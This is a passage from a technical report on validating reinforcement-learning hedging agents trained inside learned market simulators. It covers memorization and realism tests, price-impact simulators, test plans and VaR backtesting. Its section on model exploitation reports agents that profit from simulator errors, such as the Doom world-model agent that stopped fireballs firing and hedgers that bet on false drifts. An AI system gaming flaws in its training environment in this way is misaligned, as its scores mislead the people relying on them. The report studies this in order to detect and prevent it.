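where $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$ are the closest and second-closest training samples and $c$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With $c$ at 0.25, the closest sample must be no more than half as far away as the runner-up. The share of generated samples that meet this condition is the memorization ratio.

A model trained on only forty quarters may copy them. For diffusion models, a common type of generator, *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) cites a proof that the exact optimum of the training objective can only replicate the training samples. It also cites work showing that common nearest-neighbor tests miss memorization. Overlapping quarters make copies even harder to detect if validators compare index levels, because a copied quarter would have two close neighbors and would not meet a definition that looks for only one. Validators should instead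 compare daily returns over short stretches, perhaps ten days, since a model may copy one crash and place it in an otherwise new quarter.

### Why a realistic market can teach the wrong hedge

The best holding in the running case depends heavily on how implied volatility moves with the index. Each extra percentage point of volatility adds about 199 to the options' value. In the earlier example, volatility rose from 20% to 25% when the index fell 5%, or one point for each 1% fall. At that rate, a fall of 1 in the index directly lowers the options' value by about 520, but the higher volatility adds back about 199, so the best holding is roughly 320 units.

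Suppose the market model raises volatility by only half a point for each 1% fall in the index. The agent would learn to hold about 420 units. On the day the index drops to 95, it would lose 840 instead of 340, and the extra 500 is an eighth of the premium. The model could have this fault even if its index moves and volatility changes each had exactly the right distribution, so only a test of the two together would find it.

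Cetingoz and Lehalle describe a similar problem with long-short portfolios, in which losses on some shares offset gains on others. Ordinary training gives little weight to the data features that matter for such portfolios. The result of a hedge is also a small difference between two large amounts.

Hashimoto, Ozaki and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Scenario Realism*, put this in general terms. They define a "compatibility gap", written $\Gamma$, as the largest difference between the real and simulated risk of any hedge the agent could learn:

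$$\Gamma = \sup_{h}\,\big|\rho_P(h)-\rho_Q(h)\big|$$

Here $h$ is a hedge, $\rho_P(h)$ is its risk in the real market and $\rho_Q(h)$ is its risk in the generated one. They prove that the real risk of the trained hedge exceeds that of the best available hedge by at most $2\Gamma$ plus the learning error, which is the amount by which training falls short of the best hedge in the generated market. To see why $\Gamma$ counts twice, suppose it is 100. A hedge with a real risk of 1,000 might have a risk of 1,100 in the generated market, and so might one with a real risk of 1,200. Training could then settle on the second, whose real risk is 200 higher.

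They also prove that even when two markets agree exactly on a finite list of statistics, the same hedge can carry different risk in each, unless the hedge's loss is a combination of those statistics. Matching a longer list of stylized facts therefore can't guarantee a good hedge.

Their test on real data used the Nikkei 225, a Japanese share index. They fitted four market models to daily data from 2018 to 2022: geometric Brownian motion (the process that Black-Scholes assumes), a model with jumps, the Heston model, and a neural generator. They then trained three kinds of hedger on each of four tasks and tested them on data from January 2023 to February 2026. The neural generator was more realistic than geometric Brownian motion on all eight of their measures. But hedgers trained on geometric Brownian motion did better than those trained on the neural generator in four of the twelve combinations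 of hedger and task, and none of the four best pairs of generator and hedger included the neural generator.

The safest reading of these results is that realism helps on average but the hedge still has to be tested. Across the twelve combinations, the neural generator had the best average rank of the four, at 2.0 against 2.5 for geometric Brownian motion. But it was not very realistic, since its kurtosis was about 15 away from the real figure, compared with about 16 for geometric Brownian motion. None of the eight measures covered the effect of falls on later volatility.

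Nobody can calculate the compatibility gap for a real market, because its true distribution is unknown. The validators can approximate it with a few fixed hedges, such as 100%, 80% and 60% of the Black-Scholes delta. They would run each hedge through the real decade and through generated data, then compare the average loss on the worst 5% of days (126 days in the real data). This tests the simulator before any optimization. Training will lead an agent to exploit whatever errors remain, so the agent needs its own tests.

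A second approach is to test the method on a simulated market whose price process is known. *Nonparametric Schrödinger Bridge Time Series Generator* (2026) compares the profits and losses on new paths of hedgers trained on 10,000 true Black-Scholes paths with those of hedgers trained on generated imitations. The validators could do the same with the Heston model, but they should train the copy of the market model on only 2,520 simulated days, because the original was trained on only that many real ones. Cetingoz and Lehalle suggest a related check, in which a model is retrained on data it generated. If it cannot recover its own behavior from ten years of that data, there is little reason to think it recovered the real market's.

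### How prices would have answered the agent's trades

All of these tests assume that the agent's trades do not move prices. Historical data cannot test this assumption, because they record only what happened without the agent. *Synthetic Data Applications in Finance* (2024) notes that we can never observe the same market both with and without a given order.

The effect is often small enough to estimate with a formula. Studies of large orders in many markets have found a "square-root law":

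$$I = \sigma\,Y\,(Q/V)^{0.5}$$

$I$ is the expected price move, $\sigma$ the daily volatility, $Q$ the size of the order, $V$ the day's trading volume and $Y$ a constant of about 0.5. For the $10 billion book, when the index rises from 100 to 101, the standard hedge requires buying 4 million units, worth about $404 million. If $400 billion of the index trades each day, this purchase moves the price by about 0.02%, less than half the assumed trading cost of 0.05%. In a market with a daily volume of $4 billion, the same purchase would move the price by 0.2%, four times the trading cost.

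For thin markets, or for agents that trade many times a day, researchers build simulators of individual orders. An exchange keeps a limit order book, which lists all outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price. An order-level simulator predicts the next message to the exchange, such as a new order or a cancellation, much as a language model predicts the next word. A matching engine then applies the exchange's rules to update the book, and the process repeats. The agent's orders enter the same stream and change the book, so they affect the messages the model generates next. *M3* (2026) uses a simulator of this kind to stress test liquidity and estimate the effect of large orders.

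LOB-Bench made such simulators easier to compare. Nagy and colleagues tested five of them on Alphabet and Intel shares, partly by measuring how the price moved after each type of order. The best model's response curves differed from the real ones by an average of 2.45 ticks (the smallest price steps), while another neural model's differed by 126. A classifier they trained to tell real order books from generated ones scored 0.83 on Alphabet data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The simulator in *Painting the market* (2025) later got top results on LOB-Bench but still had trouble with shares whose ticks are large.

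Reproducing the market's response to a single order is an easier test than reproducing its response to a large trade, which brokers split into many small orders. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how five neural simulators respond to large trades in five US shares. In each run, they inserted 100 small buy orders or 100 small sell orders into the generated order stream, spaced to make up 10% of all market orders. They did 1,024 runs in each direction for each share, over 20 trading days.

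Part of any price move is mechanical, since a purchase uses up the cheapest offers. To separate this from the reaction of other traders, Nigmatulin and colleagues reran each test with the orders withheld from the neural network, though the matching engine still filled them. In all 25 combinations of simulator and share, the price moved at least three times as far when the network received the orders. The simulators had therefore learned to react to trades without being programmed to.

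But the reaction was the wrong size and grew too quickly with order size. The exponent, which should be about 0.5, ranged from 0.63 to 1.21. An order four times as large should move the price twice as far, but with an exponent of 0.9 the price moves 3.5 times as far. For one stock, AMD, the constant $Y$ was between four and seventeen times its usual value. Real prices also reverse about a third of the move soon after a large trade ends and about half eventually, and none of the simulators reproduced this convincingly. An agent trained in one of them would probably trade too little and underestimate the benefit of spreading its trades over time.

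Simulators that scored better on LOB-Bench's distance measures did not reliably come closer to the square-root law. Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the networks' short memory, but the two versions with longer memory also failed. In earlier experiments, MarS, another order-level simulator, produced a response with roughly the right shape, and Bodor and Carlier found an exponent of 0.55, close to the law's 0.5, for an order split into ten. Nigmatulin and colleagues say neither experiment separated the mechanical part of the price impact from the reaction.

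For one trade a day in a major index, the bank is better off with the daily market model and the formula than with an order-level simulator. If many banks' agents sold together in a crash, their combined effect could be much larger than one agent's, and no test of a single agent would reveal it.

### A test plan for the running case

*Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied that year's guidance, refers to "predetermined thresholds of acceptability", and the OCC's rescinded handbook called for model accuracy targets and standards for acceptable discrepancies, but neither gives numbers. The levels in this table are illustrative, and a bank would adjust them to the size of its book.

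| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fat tails, clustering and the effect of falls on later volatility | Real decade within the middle 90% of 1,000 generated decades on each measure | Real decade outside the middle 99% on any measure |
| Rise in implied volatility per 1% fall | Within 0.1 points of the real figure | Off by more than 0.25 points |
| Average trend in the index, up or down | Under 1% a year | Over 3% a year |
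| MMD from the years each copy missed | Smaller than Heston's in at least four of five comparisons | Smaller in two or fewer |
| Days below the 5% forecast, in ten volatility groups | At most one group outside 6 to 20 days | Three or more groups outside |
| One-day falls of 7% or more in 10,000 quarters | 130 to 560 | Fewer than 50 |
| Copied ten-day stretches | No more common than among real stretches from unseen years | More than twice as common |
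| Average loss of the fixed hedges on their worst 5% of days | Within 10% of the real figure | Off by more than 25% |
| The same losses after retraining from ten random starts | Vary by less than 10% | Vary by more than 25% |
| Expected shortfall of an agent trained in an imitation of Heston | Within 5% of that of an agent trained in Heston itself | More than 15% worse |
| Estimated price move from a typical large trade | Under 0.025% | Over 0.05% |

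The levels for implied volatility are based on how much an error affects the hedge. An error of 0.1 points changes the holding by about 20 units, which costs 100 on a day when the index falls by 5%. An error of 0.25 points costs 250, or 6% of the premium.

The benchmark for large falls comes from a longer history than the model's training data. The S&P 500 fell by 7% or more on nine days between 1950 and 2025, which implies roughly 300 such days in 10,000 quarters, with a wide margin of error. The training decade had none, so a market model that reproduced its data faithfully would probably fail the test. It should fail, because the agent will trade in a market where such days happen. The developers would have to add jumps by hand or train on older data as well.

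The developers should explain any result between the two levels and list it under known limitations in the inventory. Even a good model will have some of these results, because on any one measure in the first row the real decade would fall outside the middle 90% one time in ten by chance. A model that fails on any row should be sent back, but for a failure on the last row the developers could instead include the cost of moving the price in the agent's training.

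The validators should set the pass levels before they see any results. Developers who keep retraining until every row passes will eventually produce a model fitted to the table, so the validators should record how many versions they have received. They should also hold back some data, such as the years before 2010, and use it only to test the version they are ready to approve.

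## Testing whether the agent exploits errors in the market model

A market model that passes every test in the plan will still contain errors, and the agent may learn to profit from them (model exploitation). The agent's score does not show whether a trade works because of real market behavior or because of an error in the model, so the bank needs further tests after training.

### How training selects errors

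Suppose the developers compare 1,000 hedges, each with a true expected shortfall of 1,000. The market model misjudges each hedge by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 50. The best-looking hedge will appear to have an expected shortfall of about 840, a 16% improvement that does not exist. Although the model is right on average, the hedge with the best score is the one whose shortfall it underestimates most. Training searches far more candidates, since every setting of a policy's 13,000 weights is a different hedge.

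The hedging agent can exploit errors in the market model by taking its largest positions in the situations where those errors are most profitable. Its trades do not move prices, so it can't steer the simulated market into those situations, unlike an agent in a video game, which can steer itself into situations that its world model gets wrong.

### A bound on the gap between simulation and reality

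Model-based reinforcement learning, which trains agents in models of their environment, has a standard bound on this gap, known as the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, which is equivalent to

$$|V-\hat V| \;\le\; H\,\varepsilon_R + \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon_P$$

$V$ is a policy's expected total score in the real environment, and $\hat V$ is its expected total score in the model. $H$ is the number of steps, each scored between 0 and 1. $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in a step's score, and $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state.

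The second term grows with the square of the horizon because a model error on one day can make the scores on every later day wrong. In a 63-day quarter, an error on day 1 can affect the scores on the other 62 days, an error on day 2 can affect the next 61, and so on.

If the market model misplaces 0.5% of the probability each day and the agent's daily result can vary over a range of 2,000, the bound is 450 over 10 days and about 19,500 over 63 days, which is nearly five times the option premium. The bound doubles when it compares the agent trained in the model with the best possible agent, because the model may overstate the first agent's result and understate the second's.

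Lobel and Parr show that the usual formula overcounts, because probability that the model has already misplaced cannot be misplaced again. If the model misplaces 5% of the probability each day, the usual bound is 98, which is useless because the maximum possible value is 63. Their bound is 44. They also construct a case that reaches their bound exactly, so tightening it would require further assumptions.

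Most real gaps are much smaller than the bound. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) derives a related bound for smooth systems and checks it in 525 small test configurations. The bound held in all of them, but the median ratio of the bound to the actual gap was about 65. In the worst cases the gap nearly equalled the bound.

Errors in the score are a separate problem. Simulating more paths averages out random noise in the score but not bias. In the running case, the score depends on the option pricing model, so if that model always underprices options after the market falls, simulating more quarters won't correct what the agent learns.

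The bound assumes that each step's score has a limited range. The score has no such limit if the agent can hold any number of units, which is one reason for the hard trading limits discussed later. The bound also uses the model's largest error across all situations, while *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the error over the situations the policy reaches in the model. A low average error over historical days therefore does not guarantee a low error for a policy that behaves differently from whatever produced the data.

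Some researchers dispute how much compounding matters in practice. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that failures usually come less from accumulated errors than from single-step errors larger than the theory allows, as when a model of a game generates situations that never occur in the real game. Still, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the quadratic growth is why some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time. The bank could similarly start each simulated path from a real day, stop after ten days and value the unexpired options with its pricing model. Errors in the market model would have less time to build up, but the agent would depend more on the pricing model.

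### A false trend of 2% a year

The simplest error to exploit is a false trend. Suppose an agent values a position of $x$ million dollars in the index at

$$U(x) = x\mu - \frac{\lambda}{2}x^2\sigma^2$$

where $\mu$ is the index's expected yearly rise (its drift), $\sigma$ is its volatility and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the agent penalizes risk. Fathi and Hientzsch used a stepwise objective of this mean-variance kind. The best position is $x^* = \mu/(\lambda\sigma^2)$.

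If the simulated drift is 2%, the volatility 16% and $\lambda$ 0.01 per million dollars, the agent buys 0.02 / (0.01 × 0.0256), or about $78 million of the index. Its expected profit in the simulator is $1.56 million a year, or $0.78 million after the penalty for risk. If the true drift is zero, the expected profit is zero but the risk penalty is the same, so the agent has a risk-adjusted loss of $0.78 million. In the $10 billion book, where the standard hedge is worth about $5.2 billion, an extra $78 million would be hard to notice.

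Historical data cannot settle whether the trend is real. With annual volatility of 16%, the standard error of a drift estimated over ten years is 16% divided by the square root of 10, or about 5 percentage points. A drift of 2% would be two standard errors from zero only after 256 years. Minute-by-minute data from the same decade would not help, because the precision depends on the number of years.

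The 11% yearly rise over the training decade is consistent with a true drift of anywhere from about 1% to 21%. An agent trained with that rise left in would buy $430 million.

An agent can also profit from betting on the index's direction in a simulator with no average trend. Suppose the simulated index drifts up at 5% a year in calm markets and down at 5% in turbulent ones, each half the time. The average drift is zero, so the model passes the trend test in the plan. But the agent would switch between buying and short-selling about $195 million, for a simulated risk-adjusted gain of $4.9 million a year before trading costs.

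### The Doom experiment

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from a video game. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, recorded 10,000 games of a Doom scenario played with random actions and trained neural networks to imitate the game. The player has to dodge fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They trained a controller with only 1,088 weights entirely inside the imitation, then tested it in the real game. They repeated this at several settings of "temperature", which controls how random the imitation is.

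| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent was almost perfect in the world model but did worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. This happened because the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. A market model without jumps would have the same kind of fault. In earlier trials, Ha and Schmidhuber saw agents exploit the model in a stricter sense, by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish.

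More randomness made such tricks harder to find, but too much made the task too hard to learn. The controller could also read the world model's internal state, which made faults easier to find. A hedging policy should therefore take only inputs that exist in the real market, as the four inputs in the running case do. The experiment is old for this field, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) still describes it as a case of an agent optimizing against the quirks of a neural network.

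### Agents that moved from simulation to real prices

Hedging agents have done better than the Doom agent when moved to real data. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi, 2026) trained an agent on simulated Heston paths to hedge an option with the index and a second, longer-dated option, then tested it on S&P 500 options from 2019 to 2022. The agent's profits and losses varied about half as much as those of a plain delta hedge. They also varied less than those of the standard hedge that uses the same two instruments, at similar trading costs.

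The agent still carried its simulator's assumptions into the real market. It consistently held more of the second option than the standard hedge does, in line with the Heston model. This seems to have helped, since the agent's advantage came mostly in periods of high volatility, but a wrong assumption would have carried over just as easily.

Colombi and colleagues also removed the drift from their simulator, so that the agent could improve its score only by reducing risk or costs. They point out that François and colleagues, whose agent beat a standard hedge on real data, trained it in a market with the drifts left in. Anyone who keeps the drifts has to check whether part of the agent's result comes from collecting risk premia, the average reward for bearing risk, instead of from hedging.

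Some researchers would avoid the problem by training the agent on real prices. Colombi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mikkilä and Kanniainen in which an agent trained on intraday S&P 500 data outperformed one trained in simulation. The bank in the running case has too little daily data to train an agent this way.

### Removing profitable trades from the simulated market

Subtracting the average rise from each path would fix a constant trend but not one that depends on market conditions. The 2021 *Deep Hedging* paper, by Buehler, Murray and colleagues, offers a more general remedy. They first train an agent with no options to hedge, so that any gain comes from patterns in the simulated market. They then give less weight to paths on which that agent made money and more to paths on which it lost:

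$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\lambda G_i}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} e^{-\lambda G_j}}$$

$G_i$ is the agent's gain on path $i$, $N$ is the number of paths, and $\lambda$ is again the agent's risk aversion. The formula applies when the agent maximizes exponential utility, a score that penalizes large losses much more than it rewards gains of the same size.

For example, suppose the index rises by 1 on 60 of 100 simulated paths and falls by 1 on the other 40. With $\lambda$ at 1, the agent buys about 0.2 units. Each rising path gets a weight of 0.83 and each falling path a weight of 1.25. Each group then has a total weight of 50, so buying no longer makes money on average. The developers train the real hedging agent on the weighted paths.

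The paper proves that, without trading costs and under exponential utility, an agent trained on the original paths holds a true hedge plus a bet unrelated to the options. Reweighting the paths removes the bet. With trading costs, any drift that remains after reweighting is too small to cover the cost of trading on it.

The researchers tried this on a simulator fitted to the EURO STOXX 50 share index, with 100,000 paths of 30 days. After reweighting the paths, they trained a second agent to look for profitable trades, and its gains clustered tightly around zero. In a neural-network simulator, they also compared two agents hedging an option, one trained on the original paths and the other on weighted paths. When they shifted the probabilities of the paths slightly, the agent trained on the original paths did much worse, while the other agent's results hardly changed. They chose shifts that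 hurt the agent trained on the original paths, and they did not test either agent on real prices.

Reweighting can't add events that the simulator never generates. If no path contains a one-day fall of 10%, no set of weights will produce one. Reweighting also removes only the profitable trades that the first agent finds, so some will remain if that agent's search is weak.

Share prices probably do tend to rise over long periods, which would make zero drift a false assumption, but the agent's purpose listed in the inventory is to hedge. If the bank wants to bet on rising prices, it should do so separately, with its own limit.

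### The empty-book test

The validators can test for exploitable patterns in the market model by setting the payout $Z$ to zero, training a new agent in the same model, and running it on new simulated paths. They need a new agent because the policy in the running case is built only for a bank that has sold options. With no options to hedge, every trade adds risk and cost, so the agent should hold nothing unless the simulated market contains profitable trades. If it trades, the market model contains a pattern that a hedging agent could exploit.

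This test works where historical data fail because it measures the simulator, which can produce as many quarters as the validators want. A position of $78 million has a standard deviation of about $6.25 million a quarter, and a false drift of 2% a year adds an average gain of $0.39 million a quarter. Over 10,000 simulated quarters, the standard error of that average is about $0.06 million, so the gain is easy to distinguish from noise. Over forty real quarters, the standard error would be about $1 million, which is too large to detect the gain reliably.

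With a trading cost of 0.05% each way, an agent that buys and sells within a quarter would not profit from a drift below about 0.4% a year, so the validators should also run the test with costs at zero.

The choice of score matters more, because an agent that minimizes expected shortfall at the 95% level would pass almost any version of the test. If returns are roughly normal, it buys only when the expected gain exceeds about two standard deviations, which here means an expected rise in the index of more than 16% a quarter. But a smaller trend would still distort its hedge once it had options to cover. The validators should use a mean-variance or exponential score for this test, even if the bank trained its agent on expected shortfall.

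A variation is to train one agent for a bank that has sold the options and another for a bank that has bought them. Under a mean-variance score without trading costs, the two hedges should cancel. If the first agent buys $5,278 million of the index and the second short-sells $5,122 million, each agent's position includes a bet of $78 million, half the difference, that the index will rise.

The empty-book test misses errors that the agent can profit from only when it has something to hedge. One example is the earlier error in implied volatility, which led the agent to hold 420 units instead of 320. If the agent has sold no options and trades only the index, that error gives it no reason to trade, so the market model passes the test.

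### Further tests and their costs

| Test | Extra work | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Train an agent in a simple market where the right hedge is known | One training run | Every fault in the learned market model |
| Run the frozen policy in other market models | A few simulators, but no new agents | Errors that all the models share |
| Search for the strategy whose risk differs most between two market models | Several training runs | Errors that both models share |
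| Alter the simulated paths to hurt the agent | Repeated calculations for every path | Changes larger than the test allows |
| Train in an ensemble of market models | Several simulators and longer training | Errors that all the models share |

Using a simple market separates faults in training from faults in the simulator. Fathi and Hientzsch used the Black-Scholes model for this purpose and called it a "sanitized" laboratory. Colombi and colleagues did something similar with the Heston model, and their agent reproduced the known best hedge when trading was free.

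Running the frozen policy in other market models is probably the most useful test for the effort involved. Suppose the policy's expected shortfall is 900 in its own simulator, against 1,200 for the delta hedge. In both a Heston model and a block bootstrap, the policy's shortfall is about 1,120 and the delta hedge's is about 1,200. Losing almost three-quarters of the advantage is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove exploitation, because the agent may have learned something true that the other models lack. The comparison with the delta hedge is needed because a policy may score worse in another simulator only because that market is riskier.

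The developers can do the same during training. If the agent's score keeps improving in its own simulator but gets worse in the others, they should stop and use an earlier version of the agent.

Hashimoto and colleagues tried the more aggressive search in a controlled experiment. They treated a Heston market as real and trained agents in a Black-Scholes market, on twelve tasks with different options and trading costs. For each task, they trained a separate network to find the hedge whose risk differed most between the two markets. Agents generally did worse in the "real" market on tasks where this difference was larger, even though the two markets were the same for every task. Validators could run such a search between the learned model and a Heston model fitted to the same data, then ask traders which model behaves more plausibly in the scenarios where that hedge makes money.

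An ensemble of market models makes exploitation harder because a strategy that exploits errors has to work in several models at once. But five models trained on the same decade would all lack the kinds of events missing from that decade, so at least one should use older data or added price jumps.

### Adversarial paths and robust training

*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) tested how far small changes to simulated prices could damage a trained hedge. The method calculates how the agent's loss responds to each day's price, moves the prices in the direction that increases the loss, and repeats this within a limit on the average size of the change. In a Heston market, the agent's loss, measured by expected shortfall, rose from 1.93 on the original paths to 2.45 with a limit of 0.1 and 8.07 with a limit of 0.5. If the share starts at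 100, as in the 2018 experiments, those limits are 0.1% and 0.5% of its starting price.

These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because the method uses the whole path to find the most damaging changes, which a real market does not do. Any hedge would perform worse under such changes, so validators should attack the delta hedge in the same way and compare the results.

He and colleagues then included the altered paths in training. With only 5,000 training paths, this cut the average loss on new paths from 6.21 to 2.86, and the worst result among the trained agents from 10.62 to 3.60. With 100,000 paths, the loss was about 1.95 with or without the altered paths. The benefit with 5,000 paths seems to come largely from keeping the agent from memorizing a small sample. A bank with unlimited simulated paths should therefore expect less benefit from the altered paths, unless the market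 model is wrong.

They also tested agents on the prices of five large US shares from March 9, 2020, during the COVID crash. When the simulator had fixed settings, adversarial training improved the result on all five. On Apple, with the share price scaled to start at 10, the loss fell from 2.26 to 0.58. A simpler approach, drawing the simulator's settings at random from the range seen in past data, also helped in most cases. Adding adversarial training to this approach improved three results and slightly worsened two. The comparison uses only one price path per company, so it is weak evidence about which method is better.

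Later work is more cautious. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) trained agents on 20,000 simulated paths per share. It chose the strength of the adversarial changes separately for each share and used ordinary training when validation data did not support them. The gains varied substantially between shares and periods. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) warns that randomizing a simulator's settings can make strategies too conservative. For example, a hedger that prepares for every possible volatility may pay for protection it rarely needs.

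*Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) limits how far each training update can move the policy from a reference version, and proves that this gives some protection against errors in the simulator. Zhang tested the method only in synthetic markets.

Robust training may be worthwhile for the $10 billion book, but it does not replace the tests. Someone still has to choose how large an error the agent should withstand, and He and colleagues found that the results are sensitive to this choice.

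### Whether the guidance would have required these tests

Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 guidance names any of these tests, but the 2011 guidance came closer to requiring them. Its call for comparisons with other models would cover running the agent in a second simulator, and a thoughtful validator might treat an empty book as an extreme input. But the usual sensitivity analysis of the market model would not reveal a false trend of 2%, because small changes to the inputs would alter the paths slightly and leave the trend the same.

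Supervisors had long worried about staff who misuse a model or exploit its weaknesses, but they did not consider a user that is a program, trained on millions of the model's outputs to find the strategy that scores best.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) argues that the 2011 approach has a different gap, because it assumes a validated model will behave consistently until its next review, which is untrue of agents that keep retraining. That criticism does not apply to a frozen policy, which can exploit errors in its simulator from the first day of trading. The paper's proposal to review an agent's reward function as strictly as any other risk policy is more relevant here, since the choice of score determines whether the empty-book test can detect anything.

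The 2026 guidance's advice to assess dependencies among models also applies here, because an agent trained in a market model is an extreme case of dependency. A bank could cite this advice as a reason to run every test in this section, but the guidance does not require them.

Guidance can reasonably leave out such details, because the empty-book test would mean nothing for a credit score and a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. A specific rule fits better in the bank's own validation policy, which could require that whenever the bank trains one model inside another, validators test the two together after training, including once with nothing to hedge.

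## Comparing the agent's results with real outcomes

An agent can pass every test in simulated markets and still hedge badly in the real one. Validators' main defence against this is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what then happened. If a credit model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default, the bank can simply wait a year and count the defaults. A hedging agent chooses a position, such as 320 units of the index, rather than making a prediction, and validators can't tell from later events how many units it should have held.

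### Three comparisons for one trade

The guidance that the OCC (2011) issued with the Federal Reserve lets the form of the comparison depend on the model's objective. The agent's objective is to limit the bank's losses, so the outcome to examine is the daily profit or loss on the options and the hedge together. Leaving out interest, Fathi and Hientzsch write it as

$$\text{PnL}_i = H^O\,(O_{i+1}-O_i) + H_i\,(S_{i+1}-S_i) - TC_i$$

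Here $H^O$ is the number of options (−1,000 in the running case, because the bank has sold them), $O_i$ is the option's price on day $i$, $H_i$ is the number of index units the agent holds, $S_i$ is the index level, and $TC_i$ is the cost of that day's trade.

Take the day on which the index falls from 100 to 95 and implied volatility rises from 20% to 25%. An agent that holds 320 units loses 1,600 on them, the options lose 1,260 in value, and the bank is down 340 before costs. The validators can compare that day with:

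- **The market model's forecast.** Starting from the previous day's conditions, they check how often the market model generates a fall this large together with such a rise in volatility. This tests the market model and ignores the agent.
- **The agent's simulated results.** They run the frozen policy in the market model from the same conditions. If it loses more than 340 on one simulated day in a hundred, the real loss was bad luck of a believable size. If it never loses more than 100, there is a fault in the market model, the pricing model or the execution code.
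- **A delta hedge run in parallel.** The standard hedge of 520 units lost 1,340 on the same day, so the agent did better by 1,000.

A bank needs all three, because an agent can pass one and fail another. For example, an agent that held no index units would make large losses, but its simulated and real results would still match if the simulator forecast those losses accurately. The bank would see that the agent was useless only by comparing it with the delta hedge.

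The comparison with the delta hedge can also mislead, because the gap between the two results, before costs, is always the 200 missing units multiplied by the index's move. If the index had risen to 105 with volatility unchanged, the agent would have done worse by 1,000. In the training decade the index rose by about 11% a year, so an agent that always held 200 units fewer would have earned roughly 550 less per quarter than the delta hedge, even if it was the better hedge. The validators should therefore compare how widely the two sets of results vary and how bad the worst ones are, and treat a difference in average profit with suspicion.

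The comparison should also include a tougher benchmark. An agent that holds 320 units when the Black-Scholes delta is 520 holds about 62% of delta. If a rule that always holds 62% of delta does as well as the agent on real prices, the bank can get the same benefit without a neural network or a market model.

### Back-testing value at risk

Banks have the most experience of outcomes analysis with VaR. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for bank capital. Under its *Internal models approach*, a bank compares each day's profit or loss with the one-day VaR at the 99% level, over 250 trading days. A day when the loss exceeds VaR is an exception, and a correct model should average 2.5 exceptions a year. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone and ten or more in the red zone.

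The zones reflect how much luck affects a count this small. The table uses the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which are calculated on the assumption that exceptions are independent.

| Share of days on which losses really exceed VaR | Green (0 to 4) | Amber (5 to 9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a correct model) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
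| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19% | 80% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about one year in nine, and a model that produces exceptions at twice the proper rate stays in it 44% of the time. Because no single cut-off would avoid both mistakes, the Committee has an amber zone, where supervisors should ask for more information before they act.

The capital penalty follows from the same arithmetic. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that VaR covers only 98% of days. If results were normally distributed, VaR would have to be about 13% larger to cover 99%, so the multiplier on the bank's capital requirement rises from 1.50 to 1.70. The multiplier reaches 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid use of the model.

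Individual trading desks face a looser test. A desk loses the right to use its model to calculate capital requirements if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. A desk whose model produces exceptions at five times the expected rate would stay within the 99% limit about half the time.

The Basel rules use two versions of profit and loss. The actual version includes trades made during the day. The hypothetical version revalues the previous evening's positions at today's prices, as if nobody had traded. Intraday trading can cause an exception even when the model is sound, and fee income can hide an exception caused by the model. The bank counts exceptions under both versions and reports the larger number. A day with no data counts as an exception, so missing data can't improve a bank's record.

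Validators can use this method to compare the agent's real and simulated results. Each day, they would run the frozen policy in the market model from current conditions and find the loss that it exceeds on 1% of simulated days. They would then count the days when the real loss was larger than that day's threshold. The Basel rules exclude fees and commissions from both actual and hypothetical profit and loss, but validators should also do the count with trading costs included, because the agent's job includes limiting them. If the agent trades once a day at the close, its position is fixed between trades, so any gap between actual and hypothetical profit and loss comes almost entirely from execution.

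### The profit-and-loss attribution test

A VaR model may have the right number of exceptions even if it leaves out things that drive a desk's profits. The Basel rules therefore include a second test, the profit-and-loss attribution test, to check for such omissions. The bank calculates the hypothetical profit or loss for each of the past 250 days with the pricing models it uses for its accounts. It then recalculates each day's result with the risk model, using the real movements of only the market variables in that model.

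Suppose the desk's risk model in the running case treats implied volatility as constant. On the day the index falls to 95, the delta hedge loses 470 according to the model but 1,340 according to the accounts. The omission also matters on ordinary days, when movements in the index alone give the delta-hedged position a daily standard deviation of about 45. If implied volatility typically moves by one percentage point a day, it adds swings of about 199, which the risk model leaves out.

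The Basel Committee uses two statistics to compare the series:

| Statistic | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation (the correlation between the days' ranks, from worst to best, in each series) | Above 0.80 | Below 0.70 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two sets of results | Below 0.09 | Above 0.12 |

A desk must meet both conditions to be rated green, and one failure is enough for a red rating. All other desks are amber. The risk model without volatility would have a correlation of roughly 0.2, well inside the red zone.

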